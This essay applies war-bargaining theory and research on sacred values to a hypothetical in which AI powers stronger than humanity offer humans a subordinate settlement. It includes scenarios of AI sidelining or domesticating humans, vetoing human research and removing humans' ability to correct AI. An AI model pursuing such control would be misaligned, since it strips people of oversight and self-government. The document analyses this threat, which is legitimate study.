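# Sacred values and whether humans would refuse a subordinate settlement with AI

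## The question and the ideas it rests on

A subordinate settlement is a peace in which the weaker side keeps its life and some of its goods but gives up the final say over its own affairs. Some peoples have accepted such terms, and others have gone to war to avoid them. Humanity could one day face the same choice if artificial intelligence (AI) systems became stronger than their makers and expected to gain more by bargaining than by fighting. Whether humans would accept the terms depends partly on bargaining, which political scientists study to explain war, and partly on values that people refuse to trade for material gain, which psychologists study.

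Suppose that several AI powers exist, each stronger than humanity, and that they hold one another in check. An AI power might be a single system or a large population of copies acting together. Saying that it "wants" something does not imply that it has an inner life. The argument in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) requires only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, and that these goals can differ from what their developers intended. The AI powers in this scenario want things that a war would wreck, such as power stations, chip factories and perhaps human labour. An AI power that used its strength to conquer humans would also be weaker against its rivals.

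A calculating AI power would therefore look for an option that takes fewer resources than conquest. It could offer humans territory, income and safety in return for control of everything else. It could also sideline humans without making an offer. Sidelining means that humans lose power without a war, whether or not anyone asks for their consent. Mohseni points out that this needs no violence, since an AI that can outbid humans for land, energy and materials will leave them with less of each.

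The objection to this fairly calm picture is that humans may reject any terms that leave them subordinate, however comfortable, because they would not trade their independence for anything. An AI power that expected this might not offer a settlement, or might decide that it had to fight after all. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a country with powerful AI could reassure its rivals, raises a similar worry that a rival state might risk nuclear war to avoid an existential threat to its sovereignty. That is a conjecture about governments facing another government, and it leaves open what people would do when the stronger party is the AI itself.

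### The bargaining range

The reason to expect an offer at all comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. It starts with the puzzle of why wars happen when both sides lose something by fighting and know this beforehand. Whatever result a war brings, they would both have done better to agree on that result without fighting. In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each player, so any split that gives each at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war.

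With a much stronger side, the range moves but does not disappear. The numbers that follow are invented. Their form comes from Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, where war destroys a fixed share of the stakes and the winner takes what remains. Let everything in dispute between humans and the AI side add up to 1. The AI side wins a war with probability p = 0.9, and war destroys a share d = 0.2 of the stakes. The value of war to each side is then:

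- AI side: p(1 − d) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- Humans: (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The AI side will accept nothing below 0.72, so it will leave humans at most 0.28. Humans gain from any deal that gives them more than 0.08. Every settlement that gives humans between 0.08 and 0.28 is therefore better than war for both sides. This range is 0.2 wide, which equals d, the amount war would waste. The relative strength of the two sides, p, determines where the range lies but does not change its width.

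None of this guarantees humans a good deal. Each side can count on only what it would get if talks failed, and Mohseni's main point is that this can be much less than the weaker side had before the stronger one arrived. If the AI side could make one final offer, humans would get about 0.08. The bargaining range may also narrow over time. Mohseni assumes that as the AI becomes more capable, the damage humans can do shrinks relative to what the AI can produce. If d fell to 0.05 in the example, war would be worth 0.855 to the AI side, and the most it would concede to humans would drop from 0.28 to 0.145.

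Fearon's result rests on three assumptions that he thought mild. First, both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory. Human leaders who put their chances at 0.4 when the truth is 0.1 would value war at 0.32, which is more than the AI side would ever concede. Second, neither side may like gambling with its own existence. Third, the stakes must be divisible, so that one side can actually hand over a share of 0.15 or 0.2. Side payments help with this, since a benefit on another issue can make up for a loss on the disputed one. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) mentions Carthage, which avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by giving up Sardinia and paying 1,200 talents.

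Wars happen anyway, and Fearon offers three explanations that do not require anyone to be irrational:

- Private information: each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff about them, so they may miss a deal that both would prefer.
- Commitment problems: a deal that would suit both sides fails because at least one of them cannot make its promise to keep it believable.
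- Indivisible issues: the stake cannot be divided, or a party will not accept part of it, so that no available outcome falls inside the range.

Fearon found indivisible issues the least convincing of these, and Powell treats them as commitment problems. Writers on AI have mostly worried about the other two. Mohseni reports that the philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks failures of information and commitment are unusually likely between humans and AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which a human authority and an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broad abilities) can each attack or hold back. The game has one peaceful equilibrium and one in which each attacks because it expects the other to. Neither player holds anything sacred, so a war between humans and AI would by itself be poor evidence that human pride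 had caused it.

For someone who refuses ever to be subordinate, subordination is an indivisible issue. Shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.28 differ a good deal in material terms, but if an AI power has the final say in each case, that person has the same reason to reject them all.

### Values that people will not trade

Material need alone would be a weak reason for humans to refuse a settlement. In Mohseni's model, humans who hold a share x of all resources get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans hold everything (x = 1) and s is 1, so a share of 1/s gives them the same payoff afterwards. If AI made resources five times as productive, a share of 0.2, which is well inside the bargaining range, would leave humans as well off materially as they were before AI. If it made resources ten times as productive, the same share would leave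 them better off.

Mohseni accepts that humans who care only about consumption may need few resources to be satisfied. Those who also value being able to correct the AI end up better off than before only if the AI cares about them enough to accept correction. Extra consumption may not make up for being unable to correct it.

Psychologists call a value sacred when its holder refuses to trade it for money or other ordinary benefits, however large. The definition derives from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), which describes a value that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is offensive. The paper distinguishes routine exchanges, such as paying someone to clean your house, from taboo and tragic trade-offs. A taboo trade-off exchanges something sacred for something ordinary, such as buying another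 citizen's vote or paying a stranger to serve your prison sentence. A tragic trade-off is a choice between two sacred things, as when a hospital has one liver and two dying children.

Tetlock and colleagues tested the difference between taboo and tragic trade-offs by giving 228 people a story about a hospital administrator. In the taboo version, he could spend $1,000,000 to save a five-year-old boy or use it for other hospital needs, such as equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose between that boy and another sick boy. Readers rated their outrage from 1 to 7. In the taboo version, outrage averaged 5.41 when he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when he saved the boy. In the tragic version, it was moderate whichever boy he chose (3.72 and 3.81).

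Readers' anger at Robert also depended on how long he took to decide. In the taboo version, a slow, difficult decision made them angrier than a quick one (4.48 against 3.23), while in the tragic version it made them less angry (3.18 against 4.37). If the same pattern held for a head of government who had received terms from an AI power, citizens who saw the choice as money against freedom would think the leader more corrupt the longer the decision took, while those who saw it as freedom against survival would think the leader wiser. This is an extrapolation from strangers' judgments of an invented administrator.

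Tetlock and colleagues argue that when a community treats a value as sacred, members show their loyalty to it by refusing even to consider a price. Some economists would instead call this refusal irrational, and Fearon set irrational leaders aside when he framed his puzzle. Tetlock and colleagues also caution that what a community declares about a sacred value is a stated preference, which its members' actual choices may not match.

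Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca, who study decisions, proposed in *Protected Values* (1997) that sacred values, which they call "protected values", come from rules about actions. People care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. This explains some otherwise odd findings that Baron and Leshner summarise in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). People who hold forests sacred tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They also say that they should not buy shares in a company that fells forests, even if the purchase would change nothing because somebody else would buy the shares instead.

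The shares example matters for AI because it separates agreeing to lose something sacred from losing it. Some people may hold only that they must never agree to give up sovereignty, while others may hold that sovereignty must not be lost at all, whether by treaty or by defeat. The first group might refuse to sign anything and yet never fight. For the second, losing sovereignty without signing is no better than signing it away, so the 0.1 chance of victory may look like the only thing worth having.

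To test how firm these refusals are, Baron and Leshner asked 50 students about thirteen actions, including felling an old-growth forest and removing dying patients' organs without consent. The students said whether each action was never acceptable, "no matter how great the benefits", or acceptable if the benefits were large enough. On average they chose "never" for 57% of the items. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that might justify those actions. They could do so in about half of the cases, but withdrew only about one "never" in ten. This suggests that some of the absolute answers were given partly because the students had not thought of such benefits. In later experiments the refusals weakened when the harm was smaller or less probable, which should not happen if the value were truly infinite.

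Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues observe that people with sacred values act as if those values had infinite utility, but doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. An infinite value multiplied by a 0.1 chance of keeping it is as large as the same value multiplied by 0.9, so anyone who literally placed infinite value on freedom could not prefer a good chance of staying free to a poor one. It is safer to define a sacred value as one that people refuse to trade.

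People's reactions to a taboo trade-off also depend on how it is presented. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, found that people who are outraged by such a trade-off often go along with it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. For example, Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* reports that people are more open to organ selling when they hear that it is the only way to save lives. Adding money can instead make people angrier (the backfire effect). Baron and Leshner note that some people who would not destroy a forest for an economic gain would do it to prevent a loss. People might thus react worse to an AI power that presented its terms as payment than to one that presented the same terms as an escape from something terrible, though the second presentation is also hard to tell from a threat.

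### Sovereignty, control and survival

Humans who say their independence is not for sale could mean at least three things. They might hold sacred their sovereignty over Earth, so that no other party has the final say over any part of the planet. They might hold sacred the control of their own future, meaning that people decide how they live and can change course if they dislike where things are going. Or they might hold sacred the survival of the species, whatever condition it lives in.

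A settlement can protect one of these three things, sovereignty over Earth, control of the future and survival of the species, while violating another. Suppose humans receive a fifth of the Earth with full self-government inside it, while AI powers rule the rest. Humans have lost sovereignty over Earth, but they largely keep control of their future, at least inside the border, and the species survives as long as the terms hold. Suppose instead that humans keep title to the whole planet, with their parliaments and courts, but an AI power has a veto over energy, weapons and scientific research. Humans are still formally sovereign everywhere, but they have lost control of their future. Mohseni compares a third possibility to domestication, where the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction and the weaker one lives on the stronger one's terms. The species might survive for a very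 long time that way, but without sovereignty or control of its future.

Refusing a settlement can also sacrifice values on this list. In the running example, if humans refuse and the AI side then fights, humans lose the war nine times in ten, and the figure of 0.9 does not measure how many people survive the defeat. Somebody who holds both sovereignty and survival sacred therefore faces a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one. Tetlock's evidence suggests that observers are fairly lenient towards people who make tragic choices slowly and seriously, whichever option they choose. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) argues similarly that when the taboo against a weapon conflicts with another norm in war, it can stop constraining the individuals who must decide.

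So two people may both call human independence sacred and still answer the same offer differently. Someone who means the survival of the species can accept the fifth of the Earth if the promise is believable, but would reject a far richer deal that put survival at risk. Someone who means sovereignty over Earth loses it under either deal, so the size of the share will not change their answer.

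## Indivisible issues: can a value that is not for sale close off every bargain?

Political scientists disagree about whether a war can start because one side refuses to settle for part of what is at stake. The answer depends largely on whether the parties can offer something else instead, such as money, a turn at ruling or a chance of winning.

### Fearon's doubt

Fearon accepts that an indivisible issue, such as the succession to a throne that two princes cannot share, could in principle cause a war. This could happen only if the expected harm from fighting were small enough, and the two sides unlucky enough, that every possible settlement fell outside the bargaining range.

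He doubts that many disputes are like this. Most have several dimensions, and states can pay each other or link one issue to another until both sides are satisfied. Princes bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, though the war came that year anyway. Payment can also be combined with pressure, as when military threats in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more willing to sell Louisiana.

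If an issue has only two possible endings, the parties can still take turns or draw lots. Fearon notes that mafia bosses seem to have avoided expensive wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Governments find this harder. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon supposes that nobody thought of having the candidates reign in alternate years. This would have broken too many conventions to work at home.

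Fearon concludes that disputed issues may often be indivisible in effect, but usually because of domestic politics rather than the issues themselves. Nationalism, for example, made it harder for leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to trade territory as earlier rulers had. This does little to dispel the worry about AI, because sacred values would work through this sort of politics. A government that sold its citizens' independence might well fall, whatever the citizens received in return.

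### Powell's lottery

Powell makes a stronger claim. Even if nobody can divide the prize, there is still an agreement that both sides prefer to war. War is itself a way of allocating the prize by chance, and it destroys part of what it allocates. The two sides could instead award the prize by a lottery with the same odds and destroy nothing. With p = 0.9 and d = 0.2 as before, the expected payoffs are:

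| | War | Lottery with the odds of war |
|---|---|---|
| AI side | p(1 − d) = 0.72 | p = 0.9 |
| Humans | (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.08 | 1 − p = 0.1 |

The same method works for any costly way of settling a dispute, however complicated. A lottery that gives each side the same chance of ending up with the prize saves both sides the cost. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which the parties choose arbitration because a court case would cost more and give them about the same chances. The arbitration has to be binding, because a loser who can still go to court has no reason to accept the result.

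No court can bind states, and none would bind humans and AI powers. If humans won the draw, as they would one time in ten, the AI side would have to hand over everything, even though it would win a war nine times in ten and fighting would be worth 0.72 to it. If humans lost the draw, they would have to accept nothing, even though fighting would be worth 0.08 to them. Either side would be tempted to break the agreement if it lost, the AI side much more so. For this reason Powell treats indivisible issues as commitment problems, and counts two rationalist explanations of war instead of Fearon's three.

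A commitment problem can also produce a war that looks as if it is over something sacred. Suppose war destroys a fifth of what is at stake (d = 0.2), and humans have a 0.4 chance of winning today but will have only a 0.1 chance in a few years. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to them, while the most the AI side would concede later is 0.28. If the AI side cannot bind itself to concede more, humans who care mainly about the long run do better by fighting now, even if they hold nothing sacred. In Powell's model, the side whose chances are falling prefers to fight when the fall, multiplied by 1 − d, exceeds d, which here means a fall of more than 0.25.

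Powell adds a separate reason for war, that keeping the peace can also use up resources. If one side must keep up its forces forever to deter an attack, it may prefer to fight once and remove the threat. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev makes a similar argument about a shared prize, which can take more resources to guard forever than to fight over once. Suppose guarding a divided Earth used up 0.01 of the stakes a year between the two sides, and they valued each year 3% less than the one before. The guarding would then use up a total of 0.01 / 0.03 = 0.33 of the stakes, more than the 0.2 that a war destroys.

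This example assumes that the winner could send its guards home, which is unlikely if several AI powers are watching one another. Humans might also be too weak to need much guarding against. But an AI power that believed humans would never accept losing their independence would expect them to keep trying to regain it, and would budget for more guards. A sacred value could therefore make war more likely even after humans had signed a settlement.

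### Land and holy places

Powell's argument shows that a better agreement than war exists in principle, but not that people would accept it. Scholars of territorial conflict have many examples of people who refused such agreements.

Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, argues that ethnic war is likely when a minority demands sovereignty over the land it lives on and the state regards that land as indivisible. If either condition is missing, the two sides can make a deal. Ethnic groups see a homeland as part of who they are, and so cannot exchange it. States fear that independence for one group will encourage others to demand it. Toft compares Moscow's dealings with Chechnya and Tatarstan between 1991 and 1994. Moscow feared setting a precedent in both cases. The Chechens, who were concentrated in their region, demanded independence, and the dispute turned violent. The Tatars,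 who were more dispersed, asked only for greater autonomy, and there was no war.

The Tatar outcome resembles a subordinate settlement, and Toft explains it largely by where people lived. Humans are a majority everywhere on Earth, so in this respect they are closer to the Chechens. An AI power that negotiated separately with each government might also worry about precedent, as Moscow did, but it would have less reason to worry if it faced a single human negotiator.

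Toft argues that adding Fearon's side payments to the theory just moves the question back a step, because someone must then explain why some groups take the payment and others do not. Toft lists the Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens as groups that refused such offers. The list is good evidence that people refuse material offers for their homeland, but weaker evidence that they would refuse whatever the odds. The Algerians, North Vietnamese and Bengalis all won, and some of them may have judged, correctly, that they could get more by fighting.

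Holy places are the clearest cases of things that lose their value when divided. In *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner (2025) studies conflicts over such places, including Jerusalem and the site at Ayodhya that Hindus and Muslims both claim. His model of an indivisible thing is the baby in the judgment of Solomon, which is worth nothing to either mother once cut in half. Believers see any attempt to divide a shrine or change its status as sacrilege. Most of the obvious compromises he examines fail, including barriers between groups, separate hours for each and closing the site to worship.

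Some conflicts over holy places have ended in workable arrangements, which depended on people with religious authority. In 1979 armed rebels took over the Ka'bah in Mecca, where Islamic law forbids fighting. Saudi religious scholars found a legal basis for using firearms there, and the government put down the rebellion. In Jerusalem in 1967, Israeli commanders discussed the Temple Mount, which Muslims call the Noble Sanctuary, with Jewish and Muslim clerics. Hassner concludes that solutions failed when leaders left the clerics out. Human sovereignty has no clergy, so it is not obvious who could play this role. Courts, elected assemblies and veterans' organisations might each have some of the necessary standing.

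Disputes also become harder to settle over time. Hassner argues in *The Path to Intractability* that this happens because people come to see the disputed land as a single whole with clear boundaries and find it harder to accept a substitute. If the same happened with human control over AI, terms that people might have discussed calmly early on could become unthinkable after years of public argument.

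In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, the anthropologist Sosis agrees that shrines and sacred objects are generally indivisible, because their boundaries are clear. But he thinks sacred land can be divided, because believers hold sacred an abstract idea of the land, which may bear little resemblance to the ground in dispute. The idea can stay whole while governments divide the ground. Israeli governments from 1972 onwards proclaimed that Gaza was united with Israel for ever, but Israel handed governance of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in the 1990s and removed the last settlers in 2005.

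Israel's withdrawal from Gaza shows that leaders can drop an "eternal" claim, but Israel was the stronger party and chose to leave, so the case is little evidence of how a weaker party would respond to a demand. Sosis's distinction may still be useful for AI. "Human sovereignty" is a very abstract sacred idea, so people could accept large losses of control while still affirming it. An off switch for an AI system is much more like a shrine, because everybody can see who controls it.

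Sosis also quotes Toft, who sees no reason to expect people to undo an indivisibility they created unless somebody shows that socially constructed beliefs are easy to change. Stacie Goddard, who traces indivisibility to how parties justify their claims while bargaining, gives more weight to what negotiators say. Powell's answer to all of them is that whether people bargain harder over some issues is an interesting question, but there is always some agreement that would be better for both sides than war. To see whether this holds for a sacred value, we have to add one to the model.

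### A value on the outcome

The following extension of the running example comes from none of these sources, and its numbers are also invented. The AI side still wins a war with probability p, and war still destroys d = 0.2 of the stakes. Suppose humans now also lose s whenever they lose their sovereignty, whether they sign it away or lose it in battle, which makes this a value on the outcome. The loss s is measured in units of the whole stake, so s = 1 means losing sovereignty is as bad as losing everything material in the dispute.

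If a settlement gives humans a share x and leaves the AI side with the final say, humans compare:

- Settlement: x − s
- War: (1 − p)(1 − d) − ps

The second line contains ps and not s because humans keep their sovereignty if they win. They therefore prefer the settlement only if

x > (1 − p)(1 − d) + (1 − p)s.

The AI side's own value for war has not changed, so it still concedes at most 1 − p(1 − d). No share satisfies both sides once (1 − p)s is greater than d, which means that no bargain exists when

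s > d / (1 − p).

By signing, humans give up the 1 − p chance that they would have stayed sovereign, which is worth (1 − p)s to them. Peace can save at most d. If (1 − p)s > d, the AI side cannot compensate humans out of the savings.

As the AI side gets stronger, humans who settle give up a smaller chance of winning, and the threshold rises quickly. The table gives the threshold for three values of p, along with the threshold for a different kind of sacred value, placed on consent and explained below.

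| Chance that the AI side wins (p) | Most that the AI side will concede | No bargain if s exceeds | No bargain if c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.208 | 20 | 0.2 |

A value that is not for sale can thus still leave room for a bargain. Take s = 1.5 and p = 0.9. If humans were secure, they would not sell their sovereignty for the whole stake, since they would gain 1 and lose 1.5. But if the alternative were war, they would accept a settlement that gave them a share of 0.25, because the settlement is worth 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25 to them and war is worth 0.08 − 1.35 = −1.27. They would lose their sovereignty by settling, but they would probably have lost it in the war anyway. Whether people would trade something for money is therefore a separate question from whether they would fight for it against bad odds, and experiments that test only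 the first are weaker evidence about war than they seem.

In the table, values on the outcome also appear to matter most while the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Humans with s = 1 would reject every settlement at p = 0.5 and accept a good one at p = 0.9. If d fell to 0.05, because humans could do less damage, the threshold at p = 0.9 would drop from 2 to 0.5 and they would refuse again. The AI side's growing strength therefore has opposing effects on the chance of a settlement, since it makes humans less likely to win but also reduces what the AI side saves by keeping the peace.

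An infinite s is above the threshold for every p below 1. Even if p were 0.999999, the threshold would be 200,000, which is finite, so a one-in-a-million chance of victory would justify refusing any offer. Strictly, multiplying an infinite loss by a probability doesn't show which option is better, so we have to suppose that humans first choose whatever gives them the best chance of staying sovereign and consider everything else only to break ties. This attitude is very demanding, because someone who held it would give up any number of lives to raise the chance of independence by one in a million. It also gives no guidance to a person who treats survival as infinitely important too.

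### A value on consent

Now suppose that humans suffer no such loss when they are defeated, but lose c if they agree to give up their sovereignty. This is a value on consent. Settlement is worth x − c to them, while war is worth (1 − p)(1 − d), as in the original example. They accept only if

x > (1 − p)(1 − d) + c.

The AI side still concedes at most 1 − p(1 − d). This limit exceeds (1 − p)(1 − d) by d, so no bargain exists when c > d. That condition is the same whether p, the AI side's probability of winning, is 50% or 99%, because humans who fight do not lose c even if they are beaten.

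A loss of c = 0.21 is not sacred by any ordinary standard, since someone secure in their independence would accept it in exchange for a quarter of the stake. Yet it is enough to prevent a signed agreement with an opponent of any strength, whereas a value on the outcome would have to exceed 20 to do the same at p = 0.99. If people hold both values, the condition for preventing an agreement is c + (1 − p)s > d. At p = 0.99, a value of 5 on the outcome contributes only 0.05, so any c above 0.15 would be enough.

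There is some reason to think real sacred values are partly of this kind. The people who would not buy shares in a logging company were protecting their own conduct, not the trees. But they might not go to war for the same reason, since refusing to buy shares requires very little sacrifice.

Humans who refuse to sign need not fight. If the AI side takes what it wants, leaves humans a share of 0.2 and asks for nobody's signature, people who place a value on consent have agreed to nothing, so they do not lose c. They do better by living with 0.2 than by resisting for 0.08. The whole bargaining range, from 0.08 to 0.28, is open again as long as nobody asks them to approve the result. People who place a large enough value on the outcome would still resist, because they have lost what they care about whether or not they signed.

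This reasoning fails if people regard giving in as consent. Someone who thinks that obeying an occupier is collaboration loses c whether they sign or just stay at home, and would rather fight. People in occupied countries have disagreed about what counts as collaboration. If many humans saw obedience as consent, the value they place on consent could lead to war with a far stronger AI power, even if that power never asked for a treaty.

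### Drawing lots for freedom

In theory, Powell's lottery easily handles a sacred value placed on the outcome. With p = 0.9, the lottery is worth 0.1 − 0.9s to humans and war is worth 0.08 − 0.9s. Humans therefore gain 0.02 from the lottery however large s is, and the AI side gains 0.18. Even an infinite s makes no difference, because the lottery gives humans the same chance of staying sovereign as war would, without the deaths. To this extent, Powell is right that a sacred value of this kind cannot remove every agreement that both sides prefer to war.

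The problem is the one he identified, and a high s makes it worse. Humans who lost the draw would be strongly tempted to fight, because submitting would mean losing their sovereignty for certain, while a war would give them one chance in ten of keeping it. They also could not count on the AI side to honour a draw it lost. If it attacked whenever humans won, and humans submitted whenever they lost, humans would have to win both the draw and the war to stay sovereign. Their chance would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would do better to fight at the start.

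Whether a lottery helps when the sacred value concerns consent depends on what people think they are agreeing to. If entering the draw already counts as agreeing to give up sovereignty, humans lose c at the outset. The lottery saves 0.2 in total, the same as a settlement, so it also fails whenever c exceeds 0.2. If people think they lost their sovereignty by chance rather than by giving it away, c never arises and Powell's argument holds.

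People might find the lottery itself taboo. By definition it should not be a taboo trade-off, because nobody exchanges freedom for money. The choice is between two ways of risking freedom, one of which kills people. This looks more like a tragic trade-off, and a person whose value concerns the outcome ought to see it that way. But the Spanish throne is a discouraging precedent, since conventions there ruled out a scheme that would have been much less destructive than a war. The Mafia's success with lotteries offers little reassurance, because a construction contract is an ordinary good and the losing family could hope to win the next one.

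I think many people would likely find the lottery offensive, largely regardless of the odds. People who lose a war can still feel that they did everything they could, but if they lost a lottery, they would have to surrender with their army intact because their leader agreed to a game of chance. The people who feel this difference are the ones who care about consent, and the lottery would only be useful if they accepted it. An experiment could test this by asking people to choose between a war with a one-in-ten chance of victory and a bloodless lottery with the same odds.

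Refusal would block every deal with a far stronger party only under one of two conditions. The first is that humans valued the outcome so highly that a tiny chance of victory outweighed everything peace would save, though even then a trustworthy lottery over the outcome would still be possible. The second is that they placed a modest value on withholding consent. This would stop them signing anything, but it would lead to war only if they also thought that living quietly under terms they had never accepted was a way of agreeing to them.

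## Experiments with Israelis, Palestinians and Iranians: offering money for sacred things

In the bargaining model, if a settlement is slightly too poor for humans to accept, the AI side can add a side payment, which can only make the offer more attractive. But researchers in the West Bank and Gaza found that when a peace deal required some people to give up something sacred, an added payment made them angrier about the deal and more inclined to support violence against it.

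In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) ran experiments within surveys of three groups whose opposition could wreck an agreement between Israel and the Palestinians. The first group was 601 Jewish settlers, many of whom would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state. The others were 535 Palestinian refugees, who claim a right to return to lands and homes inside Israel, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with the Islamist groups Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

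### Six peace deals, three versions of each

Everyone in the three samples opposed compromise, so the researchers had to separate people who disliked the idea from people who ruled it out. They asked participants whether giving up the thing in dispute could be right if it benefited their own people enough. They called those who said no benefit could be great enough moral absolutists. 46% of the settlers said this about giving up any part of the "Land of Israel", 54% of the students said it about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about 80% of the refugees said it about the right of return.

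The researchers then split each sample at random into three. One third judged a bare peace deal that gave up something important. Another third judged the same deal with a material incentive added, and the rest judged it with a symbolic concession from the other side. The six deals were:

| Who judged it | What their own side would give up | Material incentive | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
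| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for the wrongs done to them |
| Students | Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up its sacred claim to the West Bank |
| Settlers | 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up the right of return |
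| Settlers | Recognise the refugees' right of return as legitimate, without taking any in | Israelis live in peace, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | The right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred claim to the West Bank |
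| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and settle only in the Palestinian state | Palestinians live in peace, free of Israeli violence | Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate, but only symbolically |

Some of the symbolic concessions can be mistaken for practical gains. For example, Palestinians giving up the right of return would have changed nothing in practice, because the deal without this concession already said that Israel would take in no refugees.

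Two of the material incentives were promises of peace. This matters for a subordinate settlement because an AI power would probably offer safety before cash.

### What the incentives did

Settlers and students who were not absolutists responded as the bargaining model predicts. They still disliked the deals, but a material incentive made them less angry and less supportive of violent opposition. An incentive made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. Ginges and colleagues found this difference in all four experiments with students and settlers, including the one that offered settlers a life without war. Absolutist refugees also reacted worse to deals that included an incentive.

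The reactions of refugees who were not absolutists are harder to explain. In a later article, Hammad Sheikh and two members of the original team mention that incentives to give up the right of return had backfired even among people who did not class it as sacred. The survey question may have missed some people who held the right sacred. People who would privately consider a trade may also resent an outsider for proposing it when nearly everyone around them treats the matter as closed.

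The team had expected money to backfire because it makes it more obvious that something sacred is being priced. Some separate conversations with families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers fit this explanation. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) report asking them in 2005 how much compensation society should give a bomber's family. People found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and 100,000 more acceptable than a million. A small sum could help a household that had lost a wage earner and perhaps its home, while a large one suggested that the bomber had done it for money.

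A payment that insults people can make them reject a deal they would otherwise have accepted. In the example of a value on the outcome, humans lost 1.5 units if they lost their sovereignty, and they had a one in ten chance of winning a war. A share of 0.25 was enough for them to settle, by a margin of 0.02. If the AI side adds a payment of 0.02, the margin should rise to 0.04. But if the payment offends them, and the offence weighs more than 0.04, they will fight.

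### What the symbolic concessions did

Absolutists in all three samples were less angry about a deal when the other side gave up something sacred too. Settlers and refugees also supported violence less, though the evidence on violence was weaker for the settlers. Ginges and colleagues express some of the changes as odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

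- Among the students, symbolic concessions multiplied the odds of intense anger and disgust by 0.518.
- Among the settlers, they multiplied the odds of intense support for a violent response by 0.25.
- Among the refugees, they multiplied the odds of feeling "joy" at news of a suicide attack by 0.519.

If half of a group had reacted in one of these ways to the bare deal, multiplying the odds by 0.518 would lower the share to about 34%, and multiplying them by 0.25 would lower it to 20%. The starting figure of a half is only for illustration.

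The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deals would work, so that probably isn't why they softened. The researchers' explanation is that people want both sides to lose something comparable, even when the other side's loss brings them no practical benefit.

That explanation is hard to apply to an AI power. Israel and the Palestinians each have something sacred that the other can ask them to renounce, but an AI power may hold nothing sacred, so humans might not be able to see it suffer an equivalent loss. It could still apologise or recognise a human right, as Israel does in some of these deals.

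### Interviews with leaders

In February and March 2007, Scott Atran and his colleagues put similar questions to leaders of Hamas, its rival Fatah, and Israel, who have more say over treaties than survey participants do. *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) gives a short account, and Atran and Axelrod later published a longer one.

Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace deal without a right of return. When the interviewers added substantial American aid for rebuilding Palestinian infrastructure to the deal, he refused more emphatically: "we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He thought an apology was important, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians had lost houses and land and something had to be done about that.

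The interviewers asked Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, whether he would seriously consider a Palestinian state on the 1967 borders if Hamas and the other main factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He answered "OK", then added that Palestinians would have to show they meant it by changing their textbooks, and that the border would have to move far enough to put Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

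The leaders reacted to money as the survey participants did, but they wanted more than a gesture. They treated a symbolic concession as a condition for opening serious talks, which would then cover land and security. This evidence is thin because it comes from a few interviews with politicians who knew their answers might become public. Marzouk, for example, could hardly have told a foreign researcher that Hamas would compromise for money.

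An older case supports the idea that the order of the offers matters. In 1951 Israel badly needed money, but it would not discuss payments from West Germany for the property of murdered Jews until Germany had publicly expressed remorse. Without that, the payments would have looked like blood money to Israelis. That September, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer acknowledged the immeasurable suffering of the Jews in a speech to parliament. He also claimed that the overwhelming majority of Germans had detested the crimes and taken no part in them. Atran and Axelrod consider the speech half-hearted, but it was enough for reconciliation to begin, and Israel later accepted payments.

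Clumsy gestures can do harm. Mustafa Zahrani, a former Iranian diplomat, recalled that in 2000 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, seemed to apologise for past offences against Iran but also said that unelected people still controlled the country's military, courts and police. Iran's leaders took this as a call for a coup. Zahrani told the researchers that symbolic statements matter if they are sincere and made without reservations.

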